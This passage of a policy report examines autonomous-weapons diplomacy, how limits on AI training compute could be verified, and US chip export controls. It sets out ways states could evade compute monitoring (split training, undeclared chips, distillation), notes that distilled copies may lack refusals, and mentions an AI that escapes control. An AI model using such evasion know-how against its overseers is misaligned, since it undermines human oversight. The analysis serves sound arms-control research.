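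Supporters of binding rules were in the majority. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. On 29 October, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on CCW members to negotiate an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

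The Red Cross is right that 163 states backed negotiations, but some of them may not want a treaty, since an "instrument" can be non-binding. Some of the 163 are also not CCW members. The campaign's count of 98 states is a better estimate of support for binding rules, although the campaign has an interest in the result.

### Voluntary declarations

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By the end of 2024, 58 governments had endorsed it, including most of America's European allies, Japan and South Korea. China, Russia and India did not endorse it. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on responsible military AI, each of which produced its own text.

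| Text | Who joined | Who stayed out | Main promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 governments by the end of 2024 | China, Russia, India | Legal reviews, testing, training and a way to switch systems off |
| The Hague summit, February 2023 | About 60, including the United States and China | Israel; Russia was absent | Responsible use, in general terms |
| Seoul summit, September 2024 | About 60, including the United States | China | Human involvement, including in decisions to use nuclear weapons |
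| A Coruña summit, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 governments present | United States, China | Human responsibility, clear command, testing and sharing information on oversight |

These declarations cover more than the CCW talks do, including decision-support software, intelligence analysis and other military AI that doesn't fire weapons. But they forbid hardly anything that a government wants to do. The United States dropped a promise of human control over nuclear weapons from the final version of its declaration, though the Seoul text later included a similar one.

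### New law, existing law or voluntary standards?

The argument for new law begins with the user's uncertainty about the effects of an autonomous weapon. If a weapon will choose its target an hour later and 50 kilometres away, a commander may have only a rough idea of the military advantage and civilian harm that the laws of war require them to weigh. Existing law does not specify how accurate that estimate must be. At the September meeting, Austria warned that without common rules each country would develop its own interpretation.

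The United States and Russia reply that the laws of war already cover every weapon, whoever or whatever selects the target. Many states must review new weapons for legality before using them. The United States and Russia also argue that autonomy can protect civilians. A drone that can tell a tank from a tractor may do less damage than an artillery barrage, and it does not panic or seek revenge.

This may be true of some weapons, and it is a good reason not to ban autonomy altogether. The argument is less convincing for weapons that attack people, because recognising a surrender is much harder than recognising a tank. Governments have also added a special rule to existing law before, for blinding lasers. Sceptics can answer that those lasers were easy to describe and had little military value, while autonomy is useful for many tasks.

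The American case for a voluntary text is partly practical. Governments can revise it as technology changes and apply it at once, without waiting for ratification as they would with a treaty. National policies can also set useful requirements, but a government can soften its own whenever it likes. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing and controls that trained operators can readily understand, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). But Scharre (2023) noted that it requires measures that "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons will work as intended, where the previous version said "ensure".

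Support for a voluntary text can fade easily, as when the United States joined the first two summit declarations but not the third. Leaving a treaty is harder, though states have withdrawn from the landmine convention. A treaty would probably help most with anti-personnel weapons, where the rule is easy to state and the legal risk is greatest. For testing and training, voluntary standards may be enough at first, because armies already want weapons that work.

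### Could anyone check human control?

Inspectors could not verify human control by looking at a weapon. Two drones may have the same engine, camera and explosive, while one waits for a soldier to press "confirm" and the other does not. Even if inspectors read the program, an army could install a different version the next day. Reading the program would also show them how the drone finds its targets and how to fool it. In the earlier game with inspectors, *c* (the secrets lost) would be high, while *p* (the chance of catching a cheat) would stay low.

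Evidence from the battlefield is also ambiguous. Anews notes that public information often does not show how much people were involved in a particular attack. If a drone hits a lorry after its radio link fails, its software may have chosen the lorry, or a soldier may have chosen it just before the link failed.

Records made at the time of an attack would be better evidence. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. The army would compute a short code from the record and give it to an international body. The code would reveal nothing about the record's contents. If somebody later questioned the attack, the army would open the record and the body would recompute the code. A different result would mean that somebody had altered the record.

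This method would make it hard to change the records after a scandal, but an army could still leave an attack out or enter false data from the beginning. A record that a soldier pressed a button also does not prove that the soldier thought about it. Staffing may be a useful clue. Suppose that 20 operators control 1,000 drones that all attack within five minutes. Each operator then has 50 drones to supervise and an average of six seconds for each, which is enough reason to doubt, without reading the code, that the operators are exercising much judgement.

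Some of the proposed limits depend less on software. A small battery restricts how far a drone can travel, whatever its program, and inspectors could measure the battery. Governments could also publish how they buy weapons, because officials often specify the human role and carry out legal reviews at that stage, as a UNODA note on a 2026 meeting explains. States would still have many ways to cheat, so an agreement would have to rely heavily on armies' interest in keeping control of their weapons.

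### A forum without consensus

Governments that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as happened with landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. They could also use the General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. China joined in 2020, but Russia has not signed the treaty and the United States has not ratified it.

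Britain considers the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) uniquely suited to dealing with autonomous weapons, and Russia calls any other forum counterproductive. Their best argument is that a treaty without the main military powers would restrain only other countries. 日本時事新聞 applies this argument to Japan, which would be bound by such a treaty while China, Russia and North Korea would not.

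That is a serious drawback, but staying in the CCW would not remove it. Every member, including the military powers, has a veto there and can use it to weaken a protocol, then decline to join. A treaty written elsewhere could at least contain the ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons that most of its supporters want.

Such a treaty would probably influence outsiders less than the landmine ban did. Campaigners can dig up a mine and photograph it, but they cannot easily show that software chose a target. Most early members of the landmine treaty also lost little by giving up mines, whereas the war in Ukraine has convinced many armies that they will need autonomous drones. A separate treaty might still limit exports and make it harder for police forces and smaller armies to buy anti-personnel systems. If supporters began preparing it before 2028, they would put pressure on the CCW experts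 to agree on something stronger. But the United States and Russia might use the rival talks as a reason to stop cooperating in Geneva.

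## Could limits on AI development be verified?

Governments could start checking a limit on the largest AI training runs with existing methods if they let foreign inspectors count the chips in their data centres. Checking the limit without exposing many secrets would take special hardware that nobody has yet built. A limit set as a fixed amount of computing would weaken every year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less computing.

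### Why proposals count chips

Developers need data, algorithms and compute to train a frontier model. Data and algorithms are files that anyone can copy in secret, but advanced chips are physical objects that few companies can make. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, counts fewer than two dozen factories that could make advanced chips in 2023. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced ones, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominated production.

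Plutonium and enriched uranium have the same advantages for inspectors. But chips give off no radiation for border guards to detect. Training a forbidden model also does not use up any chips, so inspectors would need to know what the chips had been doing as well as where they were.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. A hidden building may be hard to find, and several small centres can work together as one large one.

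### From the factory to the data centre

The readiness ratings below are Ansari's. "Near-term" means that the method needs more engineering but no fundamental research.

| Method | What it can detect | Readiness in April 2026 | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade records and a chip registry | Missing or rerouted chips | Trade data usable now, registry near-term | The size of a country's chip supply |
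| Location checks | Chips moved to another country | Near-term, using software | Roughly where each chip is |
| Power and heat measurements | Large undeclared sites | Usable now for rough detection | How busy a site is |
| Inspection | The number of chips and how they are connected | Usable now | The site's weak points and any military work there |
| Chips that report their use | How much computing each chip has done | Needs research and development | The pace of a laboratory's experiments |
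| Tests of what chips are doing | Training, as opposed to ordinary use | Usable now if the operator cooperates | In some versions, the code, data and model |

A registry would number each chip at the factory and record every sale until the chip was scrapped. Customs records can already reveal suspicious trade through third countries, but a sale that looks normal on paper may not be. American agencies are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

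A chip can also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method fails if a thief extracts the chip's key, because another device could then answer in its place.

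Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that a US House committee approved a bill in 2026 to require location tracking for exported advanced chips. A chip's location does not show who is using it, because companies can rent chips from another country.

Large data centres use as much electricity as a town and give off heat that infrared sensors can detect. But a climate simulation also uses a lot of power, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise false alarms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, treats power, heat and network traffic only as clues. It says reasonable assurance would probably take a combination of tamper-proof cameras, monitoring hardware on the chips and inspectors.

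Inspectors could start soon, because counting chips and installing cameras require no new technology. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often make up for tools that do not exist yet. But War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that inspectors would also learn how quickly a country could put its computing power to work in a crisis, and which sites did secret government work.

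The same article describes a dispute from early 1963. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to help distinguish underground nuclear tests from earthquakes, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Even with better sensors, two governments negotiating over data centres would have to make a similar judgement.

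### Chips that report their own use

Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its own operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and an owner might be able to falsify the counts. A more secure design, called FlexHEG, adds a second processor that monitors everything going into and out of the AI chip. The device has a sealed case and wipes its secret keys if somebody breaks in. It could report, for example, that a chip had performed 10²¹ operations in a month without revealing what the chip had worked on.

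Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of the device in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Ansari is more cautious and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, plus another four years for them to become widespread. Fitting the device to existing chips would avoid much of the second delay. But according to Ansari, nobody had built one or tested it against physical attack as of April 2026.

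A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but doing this to thousands would be far too expensive. Corrupting the design or the factory would work better, because every chip would then give false reports. Ansari therefore suggests judging these devices as the IAEA judges its seals, by whether tampering leaves evidence for an inspector to find.

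Both governments would also have to trust the device. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that an American design contained a hidden off switch. Publishing the design would let their engineers look for one, but they would still need to check that the factory had followed the published design.

### Telling training from ordinary use

The chips used to train a model can later run it to answer users' questions, which engineers call inference. A limit on training would require some way to tell the two uses apart.

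Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power use, network traffic and chip activity. In one set of tests it did so with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. These results come from settings where operators cooperated, and Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested whether an operator could disguise training as something else.

Another method is to make large-scale training physically difficult. Chips that train a model together normally exchange huge amounts of data, whereas answering a text question requires little data transfer. Inspectors could put chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising because inspectors would not need to see any code. Ansari is less hopeful because newer training methods can work with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.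 Nobody has worked out a limit that would stop frontier training without also restricting scientific computing.

Data centre operators could also record how their chips' time is used, listing every job. A verifier would then re-run randomly chosen parts of the work to check that the results matched. If a fifth of the listed parts were false and the verifier re-ran 20 parts, the chance of finding none of the false ones would be about 1%.

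Re-running the work means handing over the code, data and partly trained model, so it would have to happen in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Even simple totals could become more revealing. War on the Rocks warns that a rival could store them and later use better AI to work out a laboratory's schedule.

### A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP

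Suppose that two governments agree to monitor every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and that each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, roughly what an H100 achieves in practice. One chip would need almost 8,000 years to reach the threshold. Reaching it in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips. If each used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the site would draw about 45 megawatts. Someone trying to avoid detection could instead train for a year on about 8,000 chips.

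If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer can get the same abilities a year later with about a third of the computing. The table shows how this reduces the computing needed for the run. The last column gives the share of chip-hours that the operator of an inspected site with 40,000 chips, or about 350 million chip-hours a year, must account for to rule out a secret run.

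| Years later | FLOP for the same abilities | Chips for 90 days | Power | Hours the operator must account for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW | 80% |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,700 | 15 MW | 93% |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 5 MW | 98% |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 1.7 MW | 99.3% |

After three years a company could match the original model with 1,200 chips and stay far below the 10²⁶ threshold. Satellites would be much less likely to detect the site, and small errors in a large data centre's accounts could hide the training run.

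Governments could lower the threshold by two-thirds every year, but the rule would soon cover universities and ordinary companies. Some experts want to raise thresholds instead, and Ansari cites a proposal to increase the EU's from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold has to fall to control a fixed level of ability, but it has to rise to cover only the leading developers, who use more compute every year.

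It is uncertain how fast a limit on computing power would have to fall to keep up with improvements in algorithms. In 2020, OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown estimated those improvements for image recognition. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) studied systems like those behind today's chatbots. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered a guess for current models.

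| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until abilities that took 10²⁶ FLOP take 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | 4.4 years |
| Ho and colleagues, language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times (range 1.8 to 5.3) | 2.2 years (range 1.4 to 3.9) |
| Amodei, guess for early 2025 | 4 times | 1.7 years |

All three estimates are older than the models of 2026, and AI systems now do some of the research, so the current rate could be higher. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the past gain appeared only in models trained with a lot of compute. If this is still true, a cheat with few chips would benefit less than these estimates suggest.

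### How long could a pause last?

Compute also grows while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long two rivals could maintain a pause in frontier AI development. Gan offers the result as a test for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040.

In the main example, the leading country is six months ahead. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader, and the rest comes from its own research. If both countries pause and the follower secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. It would catch up in 8.6 months if it started a year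 into the pause, and in 5.7 months if it started after two years.

Inspectors have to discover the programme before it catches up. Gan gives both countries the same payoffs, before the cost of monitoring.

| What happens to a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances and the rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

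If inspectors catch a country cheating in time, the other country resumes its own research and both race. If the chance of being caught is *q*, a country that cheats can expect 3.2 − 2.2*q*. Pausing gives it 2.5, so cheating is no better than pausing if *q* is at least 32%, close to the one-in-three chance in the earlier game with inspectors.

In the model, inspectors discover a secret programme at random, at an average rate of *m* times a month. The chance that they discover it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32% when *mw* is 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Pausing instead of racing raises it by 1.5, so neither country will accept an *m* above 0.056. At that rate, inspectors need at least 6.9 months to have a 32% chance of discovery. After 18.9 months of the pause, a secret programme could catch up in less than 6.9 months, and the countries would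 rather race than accept enough monitoring.

The date changes considerably with Gan's assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last 31.8 months, but if it costs twice as much, no agreement is possible. If the leader needs two months to restart its research, the limit falls to 10.9 months. It rises to 25.5 months if both countries also commit to the same safety research and let inspectors check it, because the pause is then more valuable to them.

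Closer rivals have less time for a pause. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months. A pause between two such rivals could not begin at the original cost of monitoring.

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring as illustrations and assumed that the follower would always have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated. The model also leaves out the secrets that inspections reveal, which would raise the cost of monitoring and shorten the pause. And with a 32% chance of detection, cheating would go undetected about two times in three. A government that thought losing the race would be fatal would hardly accept that risk.

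The general result is more convincing than the dates. If countries keep adding chips during a pause, each has less and less time to react if another cheats. This suggests that an agreement should limit the number of chips as well as their use. In Gan's model, limiting the number would stop a secret programme's catch-up time from shrinking, although in practice better algorithms could still shorten it.

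### Ways around a compute limit

A cheat might divide the work among many sites. Seven centres with 5,000 chips each could carry out the 90-day run in the example. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) using machines on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are much larger, and it is unclear whether this method can scale to their size.

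A project spread across seven declared sites could look innocent at each one, so finding hidden buildings would not be enough. Inspectors would have to add up computing use across companies and perhaps across countries. A chip registry would help, because a missing chip is suspicious wherever it is. Protecting whistleblowers would also help, since many engineers would have to know about a project of this size.

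If a registry starts with new chips, the ones that countries already own are harder to cover. Governments would have to declare their existing stocks, and inspectors would compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records. Suppose the records show 500,000 chips sold in a country and its government can account for only 450,000. The other 50,000 may be broken, lost or smuggled abroad, but they would be enough to finish the training run in 58 days. Old chips eventually fail, so the uncertainty should shrink with time, but each missing chip also becomes more useful as algorithms improve.

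Developers can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, in which they ask a strong "teacher" model many questions and train a smaller model on the answers. A company could train a teacher above the threshold, keep it private and sell only the smaller model. Inspectors could still catch this if the limit applied to every training run, whether or not the company released the result.

Checks that look for large training runs could not catch a company that distilled a foreign rival's model, meaning it trained its own model on the rival model's answers, because distillation doesn't need a large run. The rival would have to notice the unusual number of questions and block the account. Copying is less of a threat to a limit that covers every leading developer, since there would then be no stronger model to copy.

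Open-weight models create a similar gap, because nobody can recall one after its release. A user can adapt it to a new task by fine-tuning, which usually takes less than 1% of the computing used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, that would be at most about 320 chips for 90 days, too few for a treaty inspector to look for. A limit on compute could prevent the training of a more capable open-weight model, but it could not affect models already released. Governments would need a separate rule on which models companies may release.

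Models can also improve after training, without any change to their parameters, if developers give them better tools or let them use more computing power on each question. A limit on training doesn't count either of these. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's files inside a secure data centre and monitoring all the inference there. This might work for a company's most valuable model, but it would mean watching everything customers did with the model, or at least how much they used it. Ansari finds that researchers have barely begun to study how to monitor inference.

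### What counting chips cannot show

Counting compute shows how much capability a country may be building, but not whether anybody will abuse it. A model that finds software flaws would require the same chips, electricity and FLOP whether it went to a hospital's security team or to an army's hackers.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to translate a model's internal calculations into concepts people can understand. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* says their methods are not yet mature enough to produce conclusive evidence that AI experts in general would accept.

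Inspectors would learn more from testing a finished model. They could run agreed tests in a protected part of a chip, which would confirm that the tested model was the one in use without revealing its files. According to Ansari, this protection did not yet work across the many connected chips that a frontier model would require. The tests would also measure only what the model could do, not what its users intended.

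Counting compute could still give governments useful warning. War on the Rocks considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without limiting their size. Each side would face fewer surprises and could keep competing. But a government that expected even a short lead to bring a lasting advantage would have little reason to agree, because warning its rival would put that advantage at risk.

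Shih, Song and colleagues argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that verification could widen the two countries' cooperation on risks that cross borders. The AI dialogue and incident channel that Washington announced in September 2026 have no means of verification, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026).

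## Do export controls and threats of sabotage reduce abuse?

American export controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese AI companies, although Chinese models have trailed American ones by only months. The controls limit who can get chips but do little about how their owners use them. Sabotage has damaged nuclear programmes without ending them, and after one attack the target government tried harder to build a bomb. Both strategies appeal to governments because neither requires the rival's consent.

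### From CoCom to Wassenaar

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Without a treaty, members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods to control, and each government licensed its own companies' exports. Exceptions for listed goods generally needed every member's consent, so one government could block another's sale.

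A firm that wants to export a precision milling machine, for example, compares its accuracy with the limit on the list. If the machine is more accurate than the limit, the firm applies for a licence and tells officials who will receive the machine and why. The buyer may have to promise not to resell it or use it for weapons, and officials may later visit to check whether the machine is still there.

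These checks depend heavily on exporters describing their goods honestly. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines and told the Japanese government they were simpler models. American officials said the machines helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. The Soviet Union stayed years behind in computing, but central planning would probably have held it back even without CoCom's export controls.

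CoCom closed in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Members agree on common control lists and tell each other about some of the sales they refuse, but no member can veto another's sale.

Export controls based on destination don't separate legitimate use from abuse. A ban on selling a chip to China stops a Chinese hospital from buying it as well as the Chinese army, while a police force in a permitted country can buy the same chip and use it to track the government's critics. In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement tried to target use more directly by adding tools for building and controlling "intrusion software" to their control list. Security researchers complained that the wording also covered their work on finding and repairing flaws, and in 2017 the members added exemptions for that work.

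### American chip controls since 2022

The US restricts AI chips mainly by destination and owner. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said that the 2022 and 2023 rules were meant to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to manufacture chips "critical for military advantage". Companies or the Chinese government have adapted to each change in the rules.

| Date | American decision | Response |
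|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for selling advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China | Nvidia designed slower chips for China |
| October 2023 | Lower limits, which covered those slower chips | Nvidia designed the H20, and Chinese firms rented chips abroad |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need | China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
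| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, relaxed in July | Smuggling grew, and China later restricted H20 imports |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell the stronger H200, with a 25% surcharge | China told its companies to limit purchases |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | China threatened countermeasures |

The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, which argued against selling the H200 to China. But permission to sell led to few deliveries. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* explains that the United States required Chinese buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing told them to keep Nvidia hardware mostly for their operations abroad.

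Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore, as the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that the United States may have allowed this because it let Washington see what Chinese companies were doing, protected the market share of American cloud services and left Washington with a threat it could use later.

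The Commerce Department restricted these rentals on 16 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre will supply a "significant volume of computing power" to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The rule also covers companies based in Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran, or with ultimate parents there. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. Separately, most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences because the department sees a high risk of chips being diverted from those countries.

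The limit for renting is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, equivalent to about 760 of the older H100s. At the speed assumed in the previous section, 760 H100s would take over ten years to do a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the rule covers projects far smaller than the training of a frontier model. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a company that rented a few hundred chips from each of many linked centres would still exceed the limit.

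Commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests videos on a social network, are exempt because the department does not think they pose the same threat. This exemption depends on use, although the rule is about ownership. A data centre's operator must therefore know that a customer is really recommending videos, not training a general-purpose model, and this could be hard to establish without monitoring the customer's work.

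The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the user received no goods, software or technology. The department now maintains that the 2023 rules already forbade exporting chips to serve Chinese customers remotely. A data centre operator in Malaysia that relied on the earlier advice has reason to feel misled. A Chinese company may still be able to rent chips inside the United States, because a domestic sale is not an export.

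### What have the controls achieved?

Smuggling has undone part of the effect of export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, or roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. Court cases and news reports accounted for nearly 300,000 of these, mostly in two large cases, and many of the allegations remain unproven. To estimate the total, Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the smuggled chips, then compared the result with an estimate based on dealers inside China. Because nobody knows the true share found, the 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

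Renting computing power overseas was similarly important. Overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing available to Chinese companies, according to an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Early reactions suggest that the November rule will hurt these companies. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Tencent's president told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China".

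Chinese manufacturers have gained sales at home. *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that they supplied 41% of the AI chips sold there in 2025, while Nvidia's share fell to 55% from the 95% it claimed before the controls. But these are shares of the number of chips sold, not of their computing power. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a finding by researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek that Huawei's best chip at the time performed 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022.

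Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and its chips to stay three to four years behind until 2030. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis is more optimistic and thinks Chinese factories could make enough processors for a large domestic market. The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because a processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI identifies as the main shortage.

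The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap between their chips. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. An earlier estimate put the best open-weight models, which include American ones, about three months behind the frontier on average. Both estimates predate the leading models of late 2026 and cover only released models, not those that companies keep for themselves.

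American companies were ahead before October 2022, so the seven-month lag does not show how much the controls contributed. The added cost of computing gives a rough idea of their effect. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that computing costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without controls, so a budget that would have bought 100 chips buys about 63. If algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year, the middle estimate in the previous section, a company needs five or six months of progress to make up the difference. This calculation leaves out shortages that no budget can overcome, and a company with fewer chips can also run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that without a reliable count of China's chips, claims about whether the controls work rest on "hunches".

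### Copying models through their answers

A company short of chips can save some work by training its model on a rival model's answers (distillation). OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

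DeepSeek has denied deliberately training its R1 model on OpenAI's answers, though it acknowledged that the web pages in its training data contained text written by OpenAI's models. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because DeepSeek has not published its training data, and the American companies that hold the account records have a commercial interest in the result. Even if Anthropic's count is right, it does not show how much the answers improved the Chinese models.

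The companies also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. Developers routinely distil their own models, and American firms have trained on books and websites without asking the authors. Using false accounts to get around a ban is harder to defend, but it is closer to breaking a contract than to stealing a weapon. The greater safety concern is that the copy may have the original's abilities without its refusals, which chip controls do little to prevent.

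### The case for and against the controls

Supporters say that the controls delay rivals. A government that leads by a year can use some of that year to test its models and repair software before a rival has the same abilities. A Hudson Institute paper argues that scale is a growing advantage in frontier AI. It estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. In its rule, the Commerce Department argues that large amounts of computing could help a hostile state design weapons, carry out cyber attacks and spread disinformation. A country with fewer chips can run fewer copies of a model, even if the model is as good as its rival's.

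The time gained through export controls is useful only if someone uses it for safety, which the controls do not require. American companies could use the whole lead to build stronger models. The controls could also give the United States something to offer in trade negotiations, but this conflicts with the security argument. If the chips are too dangerous to sell, the United States cannot consistently offer them in a trade deal, and selling the H200 for a surcharge made the security concern look negotiable.

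China also has leverage, because it produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, a metal used in chips and military equipment. In 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States in retaliation for chip controls. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that Chinese export controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. On 24 November 2026 China extended its suspension of the minerals ban for two months despite the new American rule. The Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* quotes a Fudan University scholar as saying that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch".

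The best evidence for the critics' warning about domestic substitution is that, by early November, Beijing had not allowed in a shipment of about 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong. The shipment contained nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025. Beijing seems willing to accept slower progress now in return for a stronger domestic industry later. It might have chosen the same policy without American controls, since China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. But the controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy domestic chips even though they were worse.

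Beijing objects on grounds of fairness and jurisdiction. The foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and said the United States was stretching the concept of national security to suppress China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). It also objected to "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that Washington tells a Malaysian company which customers it may serve. The commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

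The complaint has some merit, because the rule restricts ordinary Chinese businesses as well as the army, and the United States alone decides which uses are dangerous. American officials can reply that Chinese law lets the state demand help from private companies, so the distinction between businesses and the army is unreliable. China has also claimed authority over goods made abroad. In October 2025 it announced that it would require licences for some foreign goods made with small amounts of Chinese rare earths, then suspended the rule under the trade truce.

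The loss of trust may do the most harm to later agreements. A government that expects a rival to cut off its chips has less reason to declare how many it owns, and China would see a chip registry as a list of targets for the next restriction. But a country with plenty of chips and no fear of losing them may see little need to negotiate.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterring the most dangerous projects by threatening to disable them. It defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is much narrower than the US government's use of "super intelligence". A state that built such a system might use it to dominate every other state, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone, so its rivals would have a reason to stop the project in either case.

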